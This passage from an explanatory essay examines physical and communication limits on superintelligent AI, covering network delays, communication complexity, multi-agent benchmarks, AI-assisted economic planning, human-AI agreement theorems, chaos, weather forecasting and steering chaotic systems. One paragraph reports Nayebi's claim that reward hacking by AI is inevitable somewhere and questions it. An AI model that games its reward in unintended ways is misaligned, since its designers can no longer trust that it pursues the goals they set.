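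Choosing the next free file number isn't such a task, because two agents can't both take 267. But a designer can change the task by giving one agent the odd numbers and the other the even ones. Meiklejohn wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet applied these merging structures to the shared data of AI agents. He also warned that database methods may not carry over directly, since agents make errors of meaning that databases don't.

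### Waiting for light

No protocol can remove the delay that distance causes. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometers away along the surface. Light covers that distance in 0.067 seconds, so a question and its answer take at least 0.13 seconds, or about 0.2 in optical fiber. A processor running at four billion cycles a second completes more than 500 million cycles in 0.13 seconds. A signal's round trip to Mars takes between 6 and 45 minutes, depending on where the planets are.

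This limits how quickly distant copies of an AI can make decisions that depend on one another. If each decision needs a full round trip, copies on opposite sides of the Earth can make about 650,000 a day. With one copy on Mars, that falls to between 32 and 240. Traitors can make it slower. Anand and Pappas cite a proof that exact agreement takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages with f faulty agents. For ten, that is 11 rounds, which would take about 0.7 seconds across the Earth and four hours to Mars at its farthest. (Ben-Or's result shows that coin flips can reduce the average number of rounds.)

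An AI can reduce the delay in several ways. It can settle a million small questions in one exchange. It can keep three of its five machines in one city, where they form a majority and agree within milliseconds, but a disaster there would leave the other two unable to decide. Identical copies with identical data can also reach the same decision without sending messages. They need to communicate only when one learns something new, and a separate limit applies to how many bits that takes.

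Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that when a network splits, a system can't guarantee both that every request gets an answer and that every answer uses the latest data. A copy on Mars that has to respond to an accident within a minute must therefore act on its own, using instructions and information that may be out of date. A human organization spread over the same distance would have the same delay, plus the time its members need to read and discuss each message.

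## How much information must be sent or observed

If two copies of an AI hold different data, they can't compute an answer that depends on both sets until at least one copy sends the other some information. In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed a way to measure how much they must send. One party, Alice, has a string of bits x, and another, Bob, has a string y. They want to compute a function f(x, y). They agree on a protocol in advance and then take turns sending bits. The communication complexity of f is the number of bits that the best protocol needs for the worst pair of inputs. The model doesn't limit how much computation Alice and Bob can do, so a lower bound on communication applies equally to a superintelligence.

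### Comparing two files

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a one-terabyte file and want to know whether the files are identical. To be certain, they must exchange at least 8 × 10¹² bits, as many as Alice would need to send her whole file.

If they used fewer bits, there would be more possible files than possible conversations. There would then be two different files, F and G, such that Alice and Bob have exactly the same conversation when both hold F as when both hold G. If Alice held F and Bob held G, each would receive the same messages as in that conversation, and they would wrongly conclude that their files match.

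Alice and Bob can send far fewer bits if they accept a tiny chance of error. Alice treats her file as one whole number, picks a random prime between 2⁶³ and 2⁶⁴, and sends Bob the prime and the remainder after division. This takes 128 bits. Bob divides his own file by the same prime and compares remainders. Different files give the same remainder only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference has at most 1.3 × 10¹¹ prime factors in this range, which contains 2.1 × 10¹⁷ primes. The chance of a mistake is therefore less than one in a million for any two files, and using a second random prime makes it less than one in a trillion.

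Randomness doesn't always help this much. In the set disjointness problem, Alice and Bob each have a list drawn from the same n items, and want to know whether any item is on both lists. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved in 1987 that even a protocol that flips coins and is sometimes wrong must exchange a number of bits proportional to n. A fingerprint works for files because changing one bit almost always changes the remainder. With the lists, the answer can depend on one shared item, and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which of their own items it might be.

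The problem is still easy for many pairs of lists. If each list contains a random half of the items, Alice and Bob can check items one at a time, and 20 checks will almost always find a match. If both lists are very short, Alice can send hers.

### Agents with pieces of the data

Language models can fail at tasks like these even when the necessary messages are short. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents. One of the easier tasks is to find the largest number in the whole data set. In a team of 100, 99 agents can each send their largest number to the remaining agent, which sends the answer back to each of them, for a total of 198 messages. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting the whole data set, every agent may need data from every other.

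The best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged a 36.9% success rate. It averaged 62% on the easiest group of tasks and 12% on the hardest, where no team of 50 or more succeeded. With another model, GPT-OSS-120B, even teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the success rate that a single agent achieved with all the data, so the tasks themselves weren't the main difficulty.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents often exchange the right facts and then fail to combine them, but their evidence is indirect. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% with credit for partly correct answers, so many agents that failed had probably received most of what they needed. On the hardest tasks, large teams scored only 8% to 16% by that measure, which could equally mean that the data never reached them. No theorem makes either failure unavoidable. A short program could collect and sort the numbers,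 and models newer than these 2025 ones may already do better.

### Dividing thirty goods

Communication can be a barrier when a planner has to decide who gets what. Suppose two bidders want some of 30 different goods, and the value of each good to a bidder depends on which others come with it. For example, a license to broadcast in one city may be worth more with a license for the next city. Thirty goods form 2³⁰ − 1 bundles, so describing one bidder's preferences completely takes 1,073,741,823 numbers.

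Nisan and Segal proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (2006) that no protocol can always find the most valuable division with fewer numbers than that. The proof resembles the one about files. In it, the first bidder values each bundle S at v(S), and the second values S at v(all the goods) minus v(the goods outside S). Every division of the goods then has the same total value.

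Suppose that two different preferences, v and w, each paired with its own mirror image, led to the same conversation and the same division. The bidders would also have that conversation if the first had v and the second had the mirror image of w, or the other way round. If the first bidder gets S, the total value in these two mixed cases is

v(S) − w(S) + w(everything) and w(S) − v(S) + v(everything).

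One S can't maximize both unless v and w are the same. Every possible preference therefore needs its own conversation.

Accepting less than the best total value doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Selling all the goods as a single lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of that value. With 30 goods, the two bidders must exchange at least 155,117,520 bits to guarantee more than half. This is the number of ways to choose 15 goods from 30. For 40 goods, Nisan and Segal calculate that the bits would take 164 years to type.

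Machines can send data much faster than people can type. The minimum for 30 goods is 19 megabytes, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection could send the minimum for 40 in about two and a half minutes. But the minimum grows so fast with the number of goods that machines soon can't send it in a practical amount of time. For 100 goods it is about 10²⁹ bits, which would take three million years to send at a million gigabits per second.

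These bounds assume that the bidders could have any preferences at all, apart from never preferring less to more. If the planner knows that the preferences have some structure, the requirements change:

| What the planner knows | What the best division of 30 goods between two bidders requires |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | Over a billion numbers |
| Each extra good adds less value the more a bidder already has | At least 155 million numbers, though 60 are enough to get half the best value |
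| The goods are substitutes, in a strict technical sense | 30 prices, one for each good |
| The goods are identical | 30 numbers |

Approximation is especially useful for identical goods. Finding the best division of a million identical units between two bidders requires communicating at least a million numbers. If each bidder values the whole lot at at least half of some known maximum, about 8,000 bits are enough to get within 1% of the best value.

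### Hayek's argument and AI

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner can't gather the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a machine standing idle or a truck returning half empty. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a source of tin runs out, tin becomes more expensive, and people use less of it without having to learn why.

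Nisan and Segal partly confirmed this by proving that any protocol that finds the best division must also reveal prices that support it, even if everyone is honest. But in the general case these are prices for a billion bundles, and they may differ between buyers. A market with one price per good can't solve that problem either, so the theorem by itself doesn't show that markets have an advantage over an AI planner.

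Some earlier planners thought they mainly lacked computing power. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and that the economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Faster computers help if the data has already arrived. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, quoted on an economics blog (DBx 2026), the AI company Thinking Machines sided with Hayek, arguing that "[c]entral planning fails not because of insufficient intelligence" but because the knowledge that production depends on is local and short-lived.

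Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think that AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It turns what a local manager knows into data that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters process more of that data. In their model, central ownership is sure to produce more value than local ownership if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

N is the number of local managers, and K is how many of their operations headquarters can process. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce alone. With 100 managers and α = 0.5, coordination would have to multiply the value by about 15 if headquarters can process ten operations, but by only 1.5 if it can process all of them.

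There is early evidence of such a shift. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Walmart connected its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers began deciding what each store should stock. But Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. Headquarters often has hard-to-copy expertise, such as in marketing or supply chains, but a restaurant owner with a capable AI might no longer need headquarters for it.

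Information still has to be sent whichever way control moves, but a planner can reduce the number of bits by predicting some of it. If an AI predicts a million yes-or-no preferences with 99% accuracy, and people report only its mistakes, an efficient code needs about 81,000 bits instead of a million. Prediction is the best reply to the worst-case theorems, because people's tastes follow patterns and nobody has a billion unrelated valuations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that prediction works less well for unusual preferences and rare situations. A planner also can't learn that a pipe burst this morning unless a sensor or person reports it.

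### Agreeing with an AI

People and AIs might also need a lot of communication to settle a disagreement. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two honest, perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current estimate of something, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal. His theorem didn't show how long they might have to talk to reach agreement.

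Aaronson suspected that it might take absurdly long, but proved the opposite in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. They will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order

1/(δε²).

Each message raises the average square of the announced estimate by the average squared gap between the new estimate and the last one. As long as these estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds at least δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages, no matter how many facts Alice and Bob know. Sending two-bit summaries works about as well as sending exact estimates.

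Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. In an example from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), Alice and Bob each see a separate coin flip and estimate the probability that the results differ. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once, although a single bit from either would let the other work out the answer. Agreement does lead to accuracy if, roughly, each fact is less useful to someone who already knows others.

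Aaronson's result also requires a shared starting point, which people and AIs may not have. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and considers N people and AIs who must agree on M separate objectives. He proves that in some cases any protocol needs a number of bits of order

M × N² × log(1/ε),

even if everyone is honest and has unlimited computing power. He concludes that encoding "all human values" in an AI is intractable.

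That conclusion depends on how many values there are. With ten participants, a million objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes, if the hidden constant is 1. A computer can send that in a second. People would need about four months without a break at 60 bits per second, a low estimate of conscious thinking speed that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own. It is also a worst-case bound. An AI trained on human writing can already predict many human judgments, and agreement about one value often helps to predict another. The theorem doesn't show that human values lack such patterns.

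Nayebi gives a much larger bound for a narrower class of protocols, in which the participants first build shared probabilities and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too sharply. This bound grows with D, the number of possible states of the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the world, D is about 10³⁰. Agents that use other kinds of protocols may avoid this bound.

Nayebi's result about rare events matters more in practice. If two agents' beliefs differ only about an event with probability ν, a protocol that learns by random sampling needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples, or about a billion for a one-in-a-billion event. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, where an AI earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. The theorem shows that random sampling will miss rare cases, but not that an AI will find and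 exploit them. People can also name a danger without first seeing it in a sample. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

He also calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need more steps to agree than there are atoms in the universe. This number is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement takes that many steps. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces perfect rationality with weaker conditions that efficient programs can meet.

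### Fifteen thousand coin flips

Some information that nobody has yet can be obtained only by observing the world. Suppose a coin is either fair or has a 51% chance of landing heads. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of calling a fair coin biased and a 20% risk of missing a biased one needs about 15,500 flips. Reducing the second risk to 5% as well takes about 27,000. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which test is best for this kind of choice. Here that test amounts to counting the heads, so a superintelligence that sees only the flips can't do better than a student who counts correctly.

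The number of flips needed to detect a coin's bias grows with the inverse square of the bias, so detecting a 50.1% chance of heads takes about 100 times as many flips as detecting a 51% chance. Rare events also take many observations to detect. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Some observations also take a fixed amount of time, such as checking whether an implant lasts ten years in the body.

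But an intelligent experimenter can choose what to observe. There are several ways to gain from this, with very different payoffs:

- **Stopping early.** Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s how to check the evidence after every flip and stop once it is strong enough. With the same 5% and 20% risks, this takes about 6,700 flips on average if the coin is fair and 9,500 if it is biased. No other test with these risks has lower averages.
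- **Removing noise.** Patients differ before a trial begins. If a measurement taken beforehand has a correlation of 0.9 with the final result, adjusting for it reduces the number of patients needed by 81%.
- **Asking better questions.** Suppose one of a million components is faulty, and an engineer can test any group of them at once. Testing them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. Testing half of the remaining candidates each time takes at most 20, and no strategy that gets only yes-or-no answers can guarantee fewer.
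- **Measuring something else.** Weighing the coin or examining its shape might reveal the bias without any flips.

The last two can reduce the work by a factor of thousands, so we can infer little from the figure of 15,500 flips about how fast a superintelligence could do science. That figure is a limit on one experiment, and scientists can usually use a different one. Existing data may also contain answers that nobody has extracted, as AlphaFold showed with protein shapes. Heylighen is right that a self-improving AI still needs instruments and experiments, but his argument doesn't establish how many. Some data, however, contain no usable information, such as a message encrypted with a one-time pad.

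Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The amount of information doesn't rule this out, since three frames can hold millions of bits and the theory's equations are short. But the AI couldn't confirm the theory this way. For an apple that falls one meter, the relativistic corrections to Newton's prediction are around a billionth of a meter, far too small for a webcam to detect. The AI would need a much more precise instrument to find out whether Newton was wrong.

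## Chaotic systems: predicting them and steering them

Better instruments help much less with predicting chaotic systems than with predicting a falling apple, because small errors in chaotic systems grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson argue that such systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence, because an agent that can't make better predictions can't make better plans. The mathematics of chaos supports their claim about prediction, but the step from prediction to planning is weaker, because the same growth that ruins a forecast also allows a small push to have a large effect.

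### How fast errors grow

Take two copies of a chaotic system whose starting states differ by a tiny amount ε. On average, the difference after time t is about

ε × e^(λt),

where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast is like one of these copies, since it starts from slightly wrong measurements. Setting the difference equal to δ, the largest error the forecaster can accept, and taking logarithms gives Ganguly's formula for the prediction horizon, without his constant C:

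T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

Suppose errors double every day, so that λ is 0.69 per day, and the forecaster can accept an error 1,000 times as large as the initial one. The forecast stays within that limit for ten days. Instruments 1,000 times more accurate would extend this to 20 days, and instruments a million times more accurate would extend it to 30.

The formula assumes that the forecaster's equations are exactly right and that the error is still small. λ is an average, and some starting states are easier to forecast than others. Ganguly treats exponential growth as a lower bound on the error, but this can't hold over long times because the difference between two weather states is limited.

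The fact that a system is chaotic doesn't tell you how far ahead you can predict it. In 1989 Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the orbits of the inner planets grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every five million years. At that rate, an error of 15 meters in the Earth's position takes about 115 million years to grow to 150 million kilometers, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The solar system is chaotic, but astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead.

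### Twelve bounces and ten more

Pinball has a much shorter horizon. The figure of 12 bounces in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* comes from a simplified table with three round disks of radius R, separated by gaps of length L. Suppose the ball approaches a disk slightly to one side of its planned path, by a distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface is turned by an extra angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the ball leaves at least 2d/R off course. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it has missed its planned path by at least

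(2L/R) × d.

With disks of radius 2 centimeters and gaps of 5 centimeters, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ meters, the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 centimeters.

A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimeter would reach the same error after three or four bounces. A launcher a million times more accurate, to within the width of an atom, would take only ln(10⁶)/ln 5 = 8.6 more bounces to reach it.

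Heninger argues that nobody could do better than this, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely without making its speed uncertain. But the principle allows far more precision for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, the best compromise between position and speed allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ meters. That is ten million times finer than an atom, and would allow ten more bounces, for a total of about 22. The vibration of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably interfere sooner. Heninger's conclusion still holds, because even making the placement ten million times more precise doesn't double the number of bounces.

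### Where the two-week limit comes from

The usual figure for the limit of weather forecasting is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a firm limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometers across, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Measuring ever smaller motions therefore extends the forecast by less and less time. If all errors grew at one fixed rate, good enough instruments could extend it to any length.

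The standard theory of turbulence shows how this produces a limit. A swirl half as wide takes about 0.63 times as long to change. If an error needs a time τ to spread from the second-largest swirls to the largest, it needs 0.63τ for the step before that, 0.40τ for the one before, and so on. All the steps together take

τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …) ≈ 2.7τ,

however small the swirl in which the error began. If τ were five days, for example, no improvement in measurement could extend the forecast beyond 13.5 days.

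Meteorologists often call this the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how it works in detailed simulations. Within 6 to 12 hours, a tiny error scrambles the clouds in stormy areas. Waves in the air carry the resulting differences outward, and the differences keep growing. After about two weeks, even planet-sized patterns become unpredictable.

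Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out some important processes. Simulations that include them give a slightly later limit. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which measurements ten times better than today's would make forecasts useful for about 15 days outside the tropics. In other simulations with almost perfect starting data, errors stopped growing after about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

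Today's forecasts don't reach these limits. A common test counts a forecast as useful while the predicted pattern of departures from normal conditions about 5.5 kilometers above sea level has a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual pattern. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather are useful by this standard for 9.3 days. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect will become the main obstacle only when errors in the starting data fall to about a tenth of their current size.

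A superintelligence with much better instruments might therefore extend daily forecasts from about nine days to two or three weeks. Farmers and shipping companies would benefit, but the gain would be small for such an enormous improvement in measurement.

### AI forecasts that miss the butterfly

AI models now predict the weather better than the best physics-based models on many measures, and they need far less computing power. They learn from about 40 years of past weather. An older estimate was that forecasting from data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but this was for a method that relies on finding a past day almost identical to the present one. Neural networks don't need such a match, so the estimate doesn't apply to forecasting from data in general.

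However, these models don't show the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig ran six of them from starting states that differed by only 0.1% of the usual measurement uncertainty. In some models the differences grew slowly, as if nothing limited how far ahead anyone could forecast. In others, numerical noise made them grow quickly, and in some cases this noise disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent models also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

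Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing butterfly effect helps explain why the forecasts are so good. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks given every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than networks given only the slow variables at longer intervals. Leaving out the fast variables removes the route by which errors grow, but the network can still learn the average effect of those variables.

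Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, shows a similar pattern. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but repeatedly running the one-hour version gives useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. So a more detailed simulation doesn't always forecast better, even on a machine that can handle any amount of detail.

Vonich and Hakim tried to find out how good a forecast could be with ideal starting data. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and 732 starting times in 2020. For each starting time, a program ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting data to reduce the error. It repeated this many times, gradually including later days.

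The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days, and every one of the 732 improved by at least 77%. In a set of 61 cases, with more precise arithmetic and longer adjustment, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33. Nobody can make real forecasts this way, because the adjustments require data on how the weather turned out.

The result doesn't by itself contradict the two-week limit, which is about what a forecaster can know in advance. In any system that follows fixed laws, the exact starting state leads to the exact outcome. Vonich and Hakim's better argument is that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month without representing individual clouds. They suggest that errors in small motions may affect large ones less than Lorenz thought.

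Another explanation is that the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. The program could change more than ten million numbers in each starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to Pangu-Weather, its error four days into the forecast fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better fit doesn't show whether the data or the model was at fault. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the data only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. The method may help separate the two kinds of error, but it still relies on hindsight.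 The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it was, though nobody has beaten it with a forecast made in advance.

### What stays predictable

A chaotic system can have very regular statistics. Noon in Chicago on a particular day next July will almost certainly be warmer than noon on a day in January, though nobody can forecast the temperature that day. Someone who simulates a million pinball launches can estimate how often the ball will survive five bounces, even if they can't predict what the next ball will do. Averages like these are often enough to act on, which is how a casino makes money from roulette without predicting individual spins.

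Some slow atmospheric patterns remain predictable two weeks to two months ahead, when day-to-day weather no longer is. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. The model performed about as well as the leading physics-based system, from the European weather center ECMWF, and did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

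Observational weather records cover only a few decades, which makes slow patterns hard to learn. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes using an existing AI model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather, then training a second model on this data to forecast weeks ahead in a single step instead of hundreds. After some adaptation to real conditions, the second model was about as skillful as ECMWF's long-range system. Its forecasts improved as the researchers added more artificial data, so greater computing power can still help with long-range forecasting.

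Even the statistics of a chaotic system can be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe systems whose averages change chaotically, and others that can settle into one of several kinds of behavior depending on how they start. The Earth's climate may be an example of the second kind, because in climate models the same amount of sunlight can produce either a mostly frozen planet or a mostly ice-free one. Some patterns persist even in such systems, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small swirls. A superintelligence might find more of these patterns, but it couldn't recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

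Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models also often fail to forecast extremes more severe than any in their training data. This weakness comes from the models and their data, not from chaos, and physics-based models can do better.

### Small pushes

One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected on LessWrong that intelligence includes acting to make the outcomes you want more likely, as well as predicting. A saying often attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann makes a similar point: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* attributes the words instead to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was describing a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950 about using computers to manage the weather.

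The horizon formula shows why the idea is plausible. A push grows at the same rate as an error, so to move a system by a distance δ at time T, you need a push now of only about

δ × e^(−λT).

If differences double every day, a push made ten days early can be about a thousand times smaller than one made at the last minute. But measurement errors grow just as fast, so after one prediction horizon the controller can no longer predict the system's state, with or without the push. Steering for longer than that requires new measurements and new pushes.

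Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) turned this into a practical method in *Controlling Chaos*. A chaotic system passes close to infinitely many repeating cycles, but all of them are unstable, so it never stays on one by itself. The controller first measures the system long enough to locate some of these cycles and picks one that gives good performance. It then waits until the system comes close to that cycle and slightly changes a setting, such as a voltage, to steer the system onto it. It measures and corrects again on every pass.

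Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with a simple equation that biologists also use for animal populations:

next x = r × x × (1 − x).

Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and r sets how fast it grows. With r = 3.8, the population changes chaotically. A population of exactly 0.7368 would stay the same forever, but any deviation grows by a factor of about 1.8 each generation. If the population starts 0.001 too high, it will be about 0.1 away from 0.7368 after eight generations.

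To prevent this, the controller changes r by about 9.3 times the deviation. Here it raises r by a quarter of a percent, from 3.8 to 3.8093, for one generation. The deviation falls from 0.001 to about 0.00001, so the next correction can be much smaller. Random disturbances will occasionally push the population too far away for a small correction to work, and the controller then has to wait for the population to return close enough.

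The wait can be long, and in this example halving the largest permitted change in r doubles the average wait. But the controller can use small pushes to bring the system to the right place sooner. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) confirmed in a laboratory experiment that small pushes could quickly direct a chaotic system to a chosen state. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) describes a system that would normally have taken 10¹⁰ units of time to reach a target but got there in about 10.

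Chaos can even be an advantage for a controller. In a system that isn't chaotic, a small push usually has a small effect, so a large change in behavior takes a lot of force. A chaotic system contains many cycles, and the controller can switch between them with tiny changes. By 2000, researchers had used such methods on lasers, electronic circuits, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. Boccaletti and colleagues considered it an open question whether these methods could control patterns that spread across space, such as turbulence.

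### What steering needs

The limit of 12 bounces in pinball applies to a player who launches the ball and then leaves it alone. Suppose a machine can measure the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter after every bounce and give it a precise nudge. By the next disk, the error has grown but is still less than a millimeter, and the machine measures and nudges again. It can keep the ball bouncing between two disks for hours, even though it can't predict more than three or four bounces of a ball left alone.

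So a short prediction horizon doesn't prevent long-term control, as long as the controller can make corrections faster than errors grow. The data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved in the early 2000s, states that if errors grow by a factor of a in each step, the controller's measurements must supply more than log₂ a bits of information per step, on average, to keep the errors within bounds. That is 0.85 bits per generation for the population and at least 2.3 bits per bounce for the pinball. If errors grow in several independent directions, the requirements add up, so controlling a large system such as the atmosphere takes far more data.

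The controller also needs a good enough model of the system, though not necessarily the true equations. Ott and colleagues showed that it can learn what it needs from a long series of measurements. Finally, it must have physical access to something that influences the system. An AI that can watch a machine through a camera but can't operate any of its controls can't use the machine's sensitivity to steer it.

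Force can sometimes stabilize a system without any measurement of its state. Andrew Stephenson showed in 1908 that a pendulum will balance upside down if its support vibrates up and down fast enough. A 20-centimeter pendulum whose support moves 1 centimeter each way needs about 32 vibrations per second. No one has to measure the pendulum, but the support undergoes accelerations of up to 40 times gravity. The same method works for a chain of linked pendulums, whose free motion is chaotic.

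NASA used sensitivity to small changes to steer a satellite with little fuel. ISEE-3 had spent four years observing the solar wind near a point between the Earth and the Sun where their gravity and the satellite's orbital motion balance. It had too little fuel left for a large rocket maneuver, but small changes in speed near such a point lead to very different paths. According to daviddarling.info's *ICE (International Cometary Explorer)*, mission controllers began a series of 15 small burns on June 10, 1982. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* reports 37 maneuvers and five passes by the Moon, including one pass within 120 kilometers of its surface. In September 1985 the satellite became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

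This kind of steering works well in space. Near that balance point, a position error takes about 16 days to double. Engineers could track the satellite by radio, calculate its path accurately, and adjust its course with its onboard engine.

The weather is much harder to steer. In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested steering on Lorenz's three-variable model of chaos, which switches irregularly between two kinds of behavior. They kept the model in one kind with repeated pushes smaller than 3% of the error in a single observation. In the 2000s, Ross Hoffman and colleagues calculated changes to the starting conditions that moved a simulated Hurricane Iniki about 100 kilometers from its original path. In both studies, the researchers could change the simulated system directly, which nobody can do with the real atmosphere.

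Even a push that is small compared with a hurricane takes a lot of energy by human standards. Warming a block of air 100 kilometers long, 100 kilometers wide and 1 kilometer deep by one degree takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly as much energy as the world's power stations supply in an hour. Pushing earlier would take less energy, but the forecast would be less reliable, so the controller would be less sure where to push. A superintelligence could look for more efficient pushes, but it would still need sensors and equipment spread over a large part of the planet. Even if it turned a storm away from a city, it couldn't tell what the weather elsewhere would have been a month later without the push.

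## Predicting and persuading people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They accept that machines have far surpassed people at chess, but they think forecasting and persuasion have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets.

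Critics mostly accept that a limit exists but deny that people are near it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that the best known performance keeps improving. An observer in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the upper limit, and one in 2010 would have named superforecasters, the small group of people who do unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Evolution also never selected our ancestors for accuracy in such contests. The critics concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not have much room for improvement.

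In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that evidence is already falsifying both predictions. She draws a comparison with protein folding, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. That shows a long plateau can come from the limits of human methods. But physics largely determines a protein's shape, and nothing comparable determines the result of next year's election, so the comparison doesn't show how much forecasters can improve.

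### From neurons to markets

Heninger and Johnson's physical argument for a low limit on predicting people starts with the brain, where they estimate that chaos restricts some predictions to about a second. Their best evidence comes from small pieces of nervous tissue, which can switch between chaos and regularity. AI Impacts gives the example of the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smells, which normally fires chaotically. When the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognize, the firing settles into a repeating pattern specific to that smell.

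Measuring how chaotic a system is can even help forecasters, for example by giving several minutes' warning of an epileptic seizure. Before the seizure, errors in predicting the brain's electrical activity start to grow more slowly.

None of this proves that human behavior is unpredictable. Nobody has shown that chaos amplifies atomic-scale differences all the way up to decisions, and Heninger and Johnson describe the effect of chaos on behavior as a partly unsolved question. The horizon formula applies to predictions of a brain's detailed state, which a forecaster rarely needs. Someone who has voted for the same party for forty years will probably do so again, whatever each neuron is doing.

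The evidence of chaos in whole societies is even weaker. Traffic flow can vary chaotically, and some researchers have reported chaos in financial markets. AI Impacts doubts the market results and calls markets "anti-inductive" instead, because traders who find a pattern in prices will profit from it until it disappears. This limit on prediction comes from other people's intelligence, not from physics.

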